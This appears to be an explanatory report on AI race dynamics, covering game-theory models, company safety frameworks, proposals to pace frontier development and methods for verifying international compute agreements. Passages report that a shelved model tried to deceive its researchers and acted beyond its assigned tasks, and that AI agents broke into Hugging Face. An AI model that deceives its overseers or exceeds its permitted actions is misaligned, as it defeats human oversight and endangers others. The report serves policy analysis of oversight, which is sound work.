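In an arms race, each side builds weapons to threaten or deter its rival, and fears the rival's weapons. In a race to the bottom on safety, each side also has reason to fear its own product. This makes restraint easier in one respect, because a developer that tests thoroughly gets some protection from its tests even if its rival cheats, whereas a state that disarms alone is exposed. The United States and China may well be in both races at once, since frontier AI has military uses. A government that fears military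 defeat may tolerate lower safety standards at home, so the arms race may drive the race to the bottom.

### A worked example

Suppose two developers are preparing rival systems, and each can either test thoroughly or cut testing. Leading the market is worth 100. They split this evenly if they make the same choice, but a developer that cuts testing alone gets 80 and its rival gets 20. A disaster costs each of them *D*. Its probability is 1 per cent if both test, 10 per cent if one cuts and 20 per cent if both cut. Subtracting the expected cost of disaster from each developer's share gives these results:

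| Choices | Chance of disaster | Result if *D* = 200 | Result if *D* = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both test | 1% | 48 each | 46 each |
| One cuts | 10% | cutter 60, tester 0 | cutter 40, tester −20 |
| Both cut | 20% | 10 each | −30 each |

At *D* = 200, a developer whose rival tests gets 60 by cutting and 48 by testing. If the rival cuts, it gets 10 by cutting and nothing by testing. Each developer therefore cuts regardless of what the other does, and both get 10 when they could have had 48. This is a race to the bottom in the strict sense, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. At *D* = 400, a developer whose rival tests gets 46 by testing and 40 by cutting. If the rival cuts, it gets −20 by testing and −30 by cutting, so both test and there is no race. The change happens between *D* = 300 and about 333, where each developer does better by doing the opposite of what its rival does.

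Whether there is a race therefore depends partly on *D*, the harm that developers expect to bear themselves. The total harm from a disaster could be a thousand times 400, and developers would still cut testing if they expected to bear only 200 of it. Courts that made them pay for damage to others would raise *D*. So would a belief among developers that they and their families might die. Guterres cited warnings of this danger, so spreading them could weaken the race he feared. A bigger prize would have the opposite effect. If leading were worth 200, *D* would have to be twice as large to stop developers from cutting testing.

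*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyses the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. It concludes that fear of coming second makes rivals race however large the shared catastrophe would be, because the catastrophe cancels out of their calculations. It can cancel out in the example if we change it so that one careless developer is enough to raise the chance of disaster to 20 per cent. Once one developer has cut testing, the danger is the same whatever the other does, so cutting is worth 30 more to the other than testing for any *D*. But if one developer tests and *D* is 400, testing gives the other 46 and cutting gives 0. Both testing and both cutting are then stable, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

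### What the formal models add

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, is the basis for most later models of AI races. In it, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care which team succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

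In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety a little, its chance of winning rises in proportion to 1/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than letting a rival win. But it also raises the risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*. The team stops cutting safety when *se*/*μ* equals 1/*n*, so it chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or total safety if that number exceeds 1.

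With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of one half, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams, the safety level falls to one fifth and the chance of disaster rises to 80 per cent. Adding teams increases the risk because each team is less likely to win and so gives less weight to the danger of its own project. If two teams have an enmity of 0.5 instead of 1, they take full precautions and the risk disappears. A larger *μ* also lowers the risk, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

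As an exception, adding teams makes the outcome safer when teams know their own capabilities but not each other's, and skill matters enough. Only weak teams then take risks, and the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak. In the main case of Gan's model, by contrast, the risk rises from 53 per cent with two companies to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four or five.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about teams' capabilities increases the danger. With two teams and *μ* and *e* both set to 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 67 per cent if each team learns its own capability, and is the same if everyone's capability is public. A leading team can be careful if it knows the runner-up is far behind, but cuts safety to stay ahead if it sees a close rival.

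This result complicates Guterres's request that the frontier countries share information, but it concerns only information about capabilities. A country that explains how an agent escaped from a test gives its rivals no reason to test less. The teams in the model also choose their safety level only once, so they cannot respond when another team shows restraint or breaks a promise.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Drew Fudenberg of MIT and Andrew Koh of Columbia, removes that second restriction. In its model, two firms can change speed at any moment while safety research advances steadily, and disaster is possible whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only situation in which neither firm gains by changing its plan. At intermediate risk, racing and mutual restraint are both equilibria,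 and at high risk only mutual restraint is. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in the model, because a firm can build up a large lead before its rival notices. Real developers react to one another, so this model is a better guide than the 2013 result, and it supports the exchange that Guterres asked for.

Openness can still make a race worse. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that can stop for good but are unsure whether their rival is rational or will never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, while at high trust two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At intermediate levels of trust, detecting a rival's stop faster can at first make the outcome worse, because each firm is tempted to wait until the other has stopped. Gan considers the extreme case in which all companies publish their capability findings at once. No company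 can then get ahead, so they all slow to the pace they would keep under a common rule. He admits that real companies publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign rivals can read what they publish.

The risk needed to stop a race can be very high. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), a player loses only its own winnings in a disaster. If players must be always safe or always unsafe, the only equilibrium is for all of them to be unsafe until the maximum risk of disaster reaches about 52 per cent, and this remains an equilibrium up to 92 per cent. Players keep taking risks that no outsider would accept because outsiders' losses do not affect the players' payoffs.

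*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds customers, whom Armstrong and colleagues left out. If others find out that a developer ignored safety precautions, nobody adopts its products and it earns nothing. Winter's argument then applies to AI developers, who gain less from carelessness the more likely they are to be exposed.

These models show what to look for when judging whether a race is happening, though none can establish that one is. The relevant factors are how many serious competitors there are, how much each minds losing to the others, how much of the harm from a disaster each expects to bear, and whether careless developers get caught.

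### What company frameworks say about rivals

Leading AI companies publish frameworks that set out the precautions they will take as their models become more dangerous. Two of the most prominent companies have made those precautions depend partly on what competitors do.

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. The Decoder reported that the company could now adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk did not increase. According to Fortune (2025), the company would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above medium risk.

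The proviso about overall risk is sensible for one company considered alone. If a rival's model already helps people build weapons, a second model that does so adds less danger than the first. But if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all, as in the version of the worked example where one careless developer is enough. Each of the others can then truthfully say that it made little difference.

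OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* also has a strict general rule against deploying models with high-risk capabilities until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI called its original framework obsolete for systems that can hack on their own and added new requirements for development. The 2025 clause is therefore better evidence of how OpenAI thought about rivals then than of what it would do now.

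Anthropic went further in public. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. Version 3.0, which Anthropic (2026) published on 24 February, dropped that commitment. The company's main reason was that the risk depends on what all frontier developers do. It wrote in the policy that if it paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", as quoted by PC Gamer. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

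Semafor reported that a board member described the old approach as tying the company to the mast. But the commitments were never fully binding, since Anthropic had warned from the start that it might revise key ones if other developers did not make similar commitments. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has an appendix on "Commitments Related to Competitors". It also provides for regular risk reports and outside review of them.

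Anthropic's change is the clearest case of what Guterres feared, because the company itself gave competition as its reason for weakening a safety promise. But weakening the promise does not necessarily mean that Anthropic weakened its testing, and even Coxon had not seen it compromise safety for competitive reasons. It is also hard to know how far to believe the stated reason, because a company that weakened a promise for the sake of revenue would probably blame its rivals too.

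### Shorter tests, investors and China

Some evidence concerns testing itself. When OpenAI revised its framework in 2025, The Decoder noted recent reports that the company had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, its flagship model of 2023. The shorter reviews may still have been good, since OpenAI was relying more on automated tests, which take less time. But models had also become more capable and harder to test in those two years, so even a review of the same length would have covered less of what mattered. *Strategic Preemption* cites the safety researchers who resigned from leading companies in 2024, some from OpenAI, complaining that product deadlines were taking precedence over safety.

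Commercial pressure is easier to document than its effects. The report led by Bengio warns that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious rivals. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that with so much money at stake, it was hard to imagine companies restraining themselves, particularly if they were unsure of their competitors. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) described the agreement between rival executives that development should slow as a rare moment, but added that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

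One of those forces is rivalry with China. Even Anthropic combined its appeal for a slowdown with a demand to stay ahead. Its head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked the US government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China and other adversaries. Heck also wanted mandatory testing in the US, so fear of China does not always lead people to oppose safety rules. But Trump had cited the same rivalry in arguing against the warnings. A government that loosens its rules for fear of losing an industry abroad is doing what Cary accused Delaware of doing. Guterres was addressing governments and tied his warning to geopolitical divides, so he may have had a race between governments in mind as much as the one between companies.

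### GPT-6.1 Astra and other signs of restraint

On 28 September 2026, twelve days after Guterres spoke, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, and people expected a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help. Gangwar relays reports that in internal tests the new model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks.

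OpenAI gave up a finished model while its rivals went on selling theirs, and in August it had already said it would slow development of Astra because of cybersecurity concerns. This is good evidence that competition has not eliminated every standard, because a company in an all-out race to the bottom would have lowered its standards and released the model.

It is weaker evidence that competition does no damage. A model that ignores instructions and opens apps without permission is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so OpenAI's commercial interest and its safety rules favored the same decision. A model that served customers well but endangered everyone else would be a harder test. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny, little more than two months after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. And the sacrifice was short, since the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

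Outside graders have not found a general collapse in safety practices either. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter limits on AI, asks independent experts to grade the leading companies on safety. The highest grade any company received was a C in December 2024 and a C+ a year later. These grades are poor, but they were not falling. The experts relied largely on what companies publish, and they gave these grades before Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause.

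### Customers, insurers and strict jurisdictions

Winter's race to the top could happen in AI if buyers punished carelessness. A bank that wants an agent to handle payments has good reason to avoid a developer whose agents exceed their instructions. Insurers could strengthen this incentive by charging careless developers more, which would replace a distant and uncertain *D* with a yearly cost. A flat premium would weaken it, because the developer would pass on the cost of disaster and keep the gains from cutting tests. Both mechanisms need outsiders who can tell a safe system from an unsafe one, which is hard while developers control most of the test data. Both also work best for faults that customers notice.

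Strict jurisdictions can pull standards up more directly. The political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect", in which rules spread from strict places to lax ones. A company can choose Delaware's law without moving its business there, but a carmaker has to meet California's standards to sell cars in the state. It may then find it cheaper to build all its cars to those standards.

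AI rules that apply to products on sale work like California's. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The California company was thus adjusting its documents to satisfy European regulators as well. It also said that some of its internal practices already went beyond the legal requirements, so the laws may have changed its disclosures more than its conduct. Rules about sales also miss much of the danger, because AI can do harm before it is sold, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did.

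The evidence shows an intense race for capability and strong pressure on safety standards. The companies say that competition has weakened their commitments. Evidence that it has also weakened their testing is limited, and OpenAI's decision in September counts against the claim that standards are collapsing. But if models improve faster than the methods for testing them, as the Scientific Panel found, a company that keeps its precautions unchanged still takes a greater risk each year, and competition gives it a reason not to stop and catch up. Guterres's caution about whether the race had begun is consistent with this evidence.

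### Whether talk of a race creates one

Some critics object to the language of racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the view that AI development is a prisoner's dilemma in which each country does best by racing, whatever the other does. It argues that people overestimate the benefits of racing, and that a country that races makes its opponents more likely to race too. On this view, a government that justifies its haste by announcing a race makes a race more likely.

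The force of the objection depends on which version of the worked example applies. In the first version, with *D* at 200, talk changes nothing, because each developer cuts testing even if it is certain that the other will not. In the version where one careless developer is enough to cause the full danger, developers who trust each other to test will test, but a rumour that one of them has stopped could set off the race. Anthropic's reasoning in February looks more like the second version. It denied that restraint made sense while others pressed ahead, but did not deny that restraint was valuable.

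Guterres's warning could slow a race or speed one up. A minister in Washington or Beijing who hears it may conclude that the other side is already cutting corners. Guterres tried to prevent that reading by asking rivals, in the same answer, to contact each other. Two AI company leaders had already supported a joint pause in principle. Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* recounts that at Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Hassabis replied, "I think so." Amodei said that he would prefer it as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

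## Why he said isolated, unverifiable pauses will not work

Guterres said that isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied pauses would not solve the problem. The best-known plan for slowing AI at the time was Amodei's, published four days earlier, on 12 September 2026. It did not propose a pause, and parts of it address the faults that Guterres listed.

### Amodei's plan

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. He thought this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He granted that it hurt no one and did little economic damage, but thought that a swarm of agents with the same faults and greater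 abilities could have been catastrophic. He feared an internet takeover within a year, using a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers), that might cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

He used "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and that outsiders would confirm this. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that year could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models go wrong in ways that researchers can learn from. He wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

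The plan has three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the continuing access that an employee has. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess how it trains models as well as the finished products. According to ABC News, they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Anthropic committed itself to this step whatever its competitors did.
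2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. The United States and other democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Amodei sorted the possible agreements with authoritarian governments by difficulty. He thought a ban on a few plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, was the most feasible. An agreement to test models before release for risks such as cyberattacks, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. A "speed limit" on AI that improves itself would be the hardest. He argued that each side would lose little strategic advantage by slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", and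 compared the limit to Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country able to deter the other.

The comparison with missiles is doubtful in one respect. A country with enough missiles to destroy its enemy gains little from a few hundred more, so it gives up little by accepting a cap. Nobody knows whether a country can reach a similar point with AI, where more capability adds little. If a small lead in self-improving AI could grow into a decisive one, as some who fear the technology believe, each side would care a great deal about small differences in speed.

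### Who accepted the plan

Sam Altman of OpenAI called the embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said his company would have them too. He welcomed a federal framework of safety standards but said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law to act. He agreed that development should slow, but the promise ABC News reports from him is about evaluators and does not limit the speed of development. Elon Musk of SpaceXAI also responded favourably. In January, Hassabis had already given conditional support to a joint pause.

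Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated approach. In ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), he said that every company has the responsibility, incentive and ability to train its models at a safe pace by itself. He argued that companies face "significant liability" for harm and that customers will not want agents that disobey them. He added that Meta had held back its Muse agent for several months to make it safer, without first asking its rivals to do the same. But he shared one of Amodei's worries, and thought companies should use most of their computing power to serve people rather than race toward recursive self-improvement.

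Zuckerberg's example shows that a company will delay a product on its own when releasing it might be embarrassing. Amodei mainly fears systems that act while still inside the laboratory, before any customer can refuse them.

Jensen Huang of Nvidia spoke at the same conference as Amodei on 15 September. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* that Huang saw no need for new laws or a general slowdown. He said that a company that finds its product unsafe should pause and fix it, and that otherwise companies should "run as fast as they can". Amodei told the same audience that companies were using perhaps 5 or 10 per cent of the value of existing AI, so even a complete freeze would leave plenty to sell.

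Others doubted that the industry should set its own pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race. In a newsletter on the same day, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he added that Amodei was worried, but not enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public.

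The mathematician Olle Häggström complained that Amodei's plan was far too weak. He compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. The plan, he wrote, was like slowing to about 50 when the only safe course was to stop the car. He recalls the comparison in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026), and later revised one of its numbers.

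### What a lone pause can achieve

Anthropic argued against an isolated pause in June 2026, three months before Guterres did. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*, the company conceded that one developer could stop more easily than several, but thought a lone pause would mostly hand the lead to whoever continued.

How much a lone pause achieves depends on who stops and how far ahead they are. Suppose the leading developer is six months ahead of the next and stops for a year. For the first six months, the most advanced AI in the world gets no better while the second developer catches up. After that, the second developer moves ahead, so the year-long pause delays progress by only six months. If the leader had been one month ahead, the delay would have been one month. If the second developer had stopped instead, the most advanced AI would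 have kept improving as before, unless the leader slowed down once nobody was close behind.

The same reasoning applies to countries. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI. The US lead over China is much shorter than that. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) concludes that the United States probably cannot make the risk that small without an international agreement.

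Yet Lifland still wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible. He thinks it would buy time and show China that the United States was serious. The US government should then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. American companies should resume only if that failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. This answers the charge of isolation well, because Lifland accepts that a lone pause cannot last and would give up part of the American lead for a chance at a joint one. The risk is that Beijing uses the months to catch up, which would leave Washington with less to offer in the negotiation.

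A company that acts alone may also set an example. OpenAI promised to admit evaluators within days of Anthropic's promise to do so. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) describes one way such examples spread. When a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few such messages, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He has reason to favor his own strategy, but the evaluator promises fit his account.

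Accepting evaluators, though, is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work. On the speed of development, the voluntary steps were much smaller. In the November essay, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that people can build it safely. He proposed a legally required waiting period before a company uses a new frontier model to improve its successors. Anthropic immediately adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

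Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the law Amodei has in mind would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. The gap between the law's 60-day minimum and the 14 days Anthropic will wait on its own roughly indicates how much shorter a pause becomes when a company acts alone. Häggström could hardly find words for the offer, and wrote that he should have put Amodei's proposed speed at 85 km/h.

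Guterres was right about long pauses, because a lone developer or country cannot hold back the frontier for longer than its own lead. He may have been too dismissive of short pauses, although he said nothing against a short pause that leads to talks, which is a step toward the coordination he asked for.

### Who bears the cost

Companies that pause voluntarily are likely to be the more careful ones. If five companies are working at the frontier and the two most careful stop, the remaining three are on average less careful than the original five, even though none of them has changed its behaviour. The two that stopped, which least needed to pause, lose customers, some of their influence over the industry, and perhaps staff who want to work on the newest systems.

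The burden also depends on what has to stop. A pause on releases hardly affects a company that uses its best models internally. A pause on large training runs still lets developers use existing models for AI research. Anthropic's 14 days apply only to models that advance the frontier, and only to their use in making future models more capable. Each of these rules is reasonable, but each would restrict some companies much more than others, and companies will favour the rule that restricts them least.

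A slowdown that preserves the existing order also favors the companies in the lead. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares, at a valuation close to $1 trillion, only days before its June appeal. Whatever Anthropic's motives were, a leading company would lose less than its rivals if they all slowed down together.

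Amodei's third step may also look that way from Beijing. He wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice "the United States' lead in AI", and in November he put talks with China alongside "holding the line on export controls", the US restrictions on selling advanced chips. China would be agreeing to stay second while the United States limited its supply of chips. Even the same limit on pace for both countries would take away China's chance to catch up.

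A pause does not have to restrict every developer equally. The most capable systems are the most dangerous, so a rule that stops two companies and leaves two hundred alone may be a good one. A speed limit also restrains only fast drivers, but it applies to everyone on the road, and the fast drivers did not have to volunteer. Governments can even agree to unequal limits. In SALT I, a 1972 missile agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated terms that let the Soviets keep more missile launchers because the Americans were ahead in warheads and bombers. When Guterres objected to pauses that are "unevenly applied", he probably meant that the burden would fall on whoever was most willing to accept it.

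### Why trust is not enough

Even a pause that every developer joined on equal terms would be fragile if nobody could check it. As in the two-developer example, each developer may keep pausing only if it expects the other to do the same, so suspicion can end a joint pause even if nobody has cheated.

AI development easily arouses suspicion because developers train models in ordinary-looking data centres, often on the same kinds of machine that serve their customers, and outsiders may not see a model until its release. Early accounts of the attack on Hugging Face showed how wrong outsiders can be.

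Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step in making any commitment on pace verifiable, and cited the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective only because a government can impose serious penalties on the bank. An evaluator at Anthropic who finds a broken promise can report it, but cannot fine anyone or shut anything down. American evaluators in American companies may reassure the American public, but a Chinese official would have to take their word, and China would have to admit comparable evaluators.

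Insisting on verification also carries a risk, because a government that does not want an agreement can always ask for more inspections. The classic case is the negotiation over a complete ban on nuclear testing, which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union began in 1958. By early 1963 the dispute had come down to how many times a year inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The United States wanted at least seven visits and the Soviet Union offered three. They never agreed on a number. In August 1963 the three countries signed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from a distance, and they went on testing underground for decades.

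When compliance is hard to verify, negotiators can choose rules that are easier to check or accept imperfect verification. American officials in the 1980s called verification effective if it would reveal a significant violation early enough for the other side to respond. Guterres's demand for "more than good intentions" fits that standard. But with AI, there might be little time to respond. A few dozen hidden missiles would barely have changed the nuclear balance, whereas a few months of hidden recursive self-improvement might greatly change the balance in AI.

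Governments can prepare the tools to verify a pause before they agree to one. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, took up the idea. It recommended that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical means. On 24 November, Xinhua reports, Guterres asked the Security Council for common baselines for frontier systems and "common methods to evaluate and verify risks". Verifying a pause would require checking what developers are doing as well as what their models can do.

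### How inspectors could check an agreement

Most proposals for verifying a pause start with the chips, because anyone can copy software or a trained model in minutes, but advanced AI chips are scarce physical objects that only a few factories can make. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, identifies six largely independent ways to oversee projects that use thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. The paper concludes that states could eventually verify compliance, but that engineers had yet to build or test much of the technology.

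Inspectors would first have to count the chips. Nvidia designs most of them and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those, so inspectors could compare factory records with a register of owners. A gap between the two would show that chips were missing, but not where they had gone, and the method fails for any factory that inspectors cannot enter, including China's own. Existing stocks are also poorly counted. The Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China during the previous year.

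Chips could also report roughly where they are. A trusted server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, or 5 milliseconds each way, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server. That is enough to show that a chip registered in Texas has not moved to Asia. The test does not show what the chip is computing, and a thief who extracts the key can fake the reply. An owner can also disconnect the chip, although its silence would be a reason to investigate.

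Large data centres are hard to hide. A hundred thousand of Nvidia's H100 chips, a model from 2022, need about 140 megawatts with their servers and cooling, roughly the average demand of 100,000 American homes. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* therefore proposes a deal with China to limit how many gigawatts of new data centres each country may add. The limit is crude, but neither country would have to let the other inside its data centres. It would not restrict existing capacity, though, so a country could comply while moving chips from serving customers to improving AI, a change satellites could not detect.

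To find out what the chips are doing, inspectors would need developers to declare their training runs, and would then check whether those runs account for the chips' computing time. An H100 can do about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in training, but in practice does perhaps 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 100,000 of them do 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, so a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations takes 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. If a developer with that many chips declares one such run in 90 days, inspectors will want to know how it used them for the other 61 days.

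The declared run could still be a cover for a different one. Yonadav Shavit proposed a test for this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would hand over a record of the whole run. Inspectors would then repeat short stretches of it to see whether they got the same snapshots. They could check just a sample of the chips. If 1 per cent of the chips had done hidden work, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time.

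Declarations miss two important kinds of progress. A developer who finds a way to train an equally good model with half the computing power can advance under any limit on computing. Much of recursive self-improvement also consists of running finished models as researchers, which looks from the outside like answering customers. Devices on the cables between chips can help to spot training, because training one large model needs heavy traffic among thousands of chips. They would be much less useful for distinguishing an AI doing research from one answering customers. So the speed limit that Amodei considers hardest to negotiate is also the hardest to check.

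On-site inspectors can count machines, read serial numbers, examine logs and question staff. They may also see trade secrets or military work, which gives governments a reason to keep them out. Routine visits cover only declared sites, so a serious agreement would also need to let inspectors visit suspected undeclared sites at short notice.

Whistleblowers can report things that no instrument measures, such as a plan to cheat or a site missing from every list. A secret project at the frontier would need many skilled people, and any of them might talk. Coxon and the anonymous staff at Anthropic and OpenAI talked even without a treaty to protect them. But people are less likely to come forward under a government that imprisons leakers, and inspectors would still have to confirm what whistleblowers told them.

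These methods work best together. If four of them each had an even chance of catching a hidden project, and their failures were independent, the project would escape all four only one time in sixteen. Real failures would be correlated, since a government that builds a data centre underground will also watch its engineers. The size of the clusters a treaty forbids matters even more. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty in 2025 that would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s. Sixteen such chips fit into two servers, which no satellite could find, so the treaty would have to depend on chip records, inspectors and informants.

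### Pauses that scientists called

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter called for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. It anticipated most of what Guterres would say three years later, but its drafters had no way to bring such a pause about. More than 30,000 people signed, but no leading developer announced that it was stopping. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, launched an AI company in July 2023.

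The letter's failure is weak evidence about isolated pauses, since nobody tried one. It does show that describing a joint pause well is not enough to start one. The letter's supporters can point out that Britain held the first government summit on AI safety that November, though ChatGPT's sudden success might have led to a summit anyway.

Biologists had done much better. In July 1974, Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because these might create dangerous microbes. The following February, about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. In 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned these precautions into guidelines for the research it funded. No inspector had checked compliance with the moratorium,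 but historians know of no serious breach.

Asilomar is the best counterexample to Guterres's claim. A voluntary, unverifiable pause held and led to rules. But it was not isolated, because the few laboratories able to do the work joined in. They relied heavily on public grants and their colleagues' good opinion, so anyone who broke the pause and published the results would have been exposed and might have lost both. The pause was also short, and there was no industry yet to lose. Frontier AI resembles the biology of 1974 only in having few laboratories. Its developers have investors to satisfy and can profit from a forbidden result without publishing it.

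### Arms control with and without inspections

In its June appeal, Anthropic cited arms control as a model for "a global coordination mechanism", but Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* found the appeal short on specifics. Those specifics matter because arms control has a mixed record.

While the nuclear powers were arguing about inspections, they also tried a voluntary pause. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing in November 1958. France had not joined, and exploded its first bomb in February 1960. On 1 September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing, and it went on to conduct dozens of tests, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. It must have been preparing for months, but its rivals could only detect tests, not the preparations for them. A pause in training AI would have the same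 weakness if developers kept collecting chips and ideas, because the first to break it could resume training quickly.

President Nixon ended the US offensive biological weapons programme in 1969 without waiting for Moscow, and the Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. Lifland hopes an American pause would set this sort of example. But the convention had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. When anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, the Soviet government blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the extent of the programme only after one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

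Much of the Soviet biological weapons work took place in institutes that appeared to make vaccines and medicines, just as a forbidden AI project could run in the same data centre as a chatbot. This case supports Guterres's point about verification more strongly than any other. It is also a reason to expect less from whistleblowers, since a very large workforce kept the secret for well over a decade.

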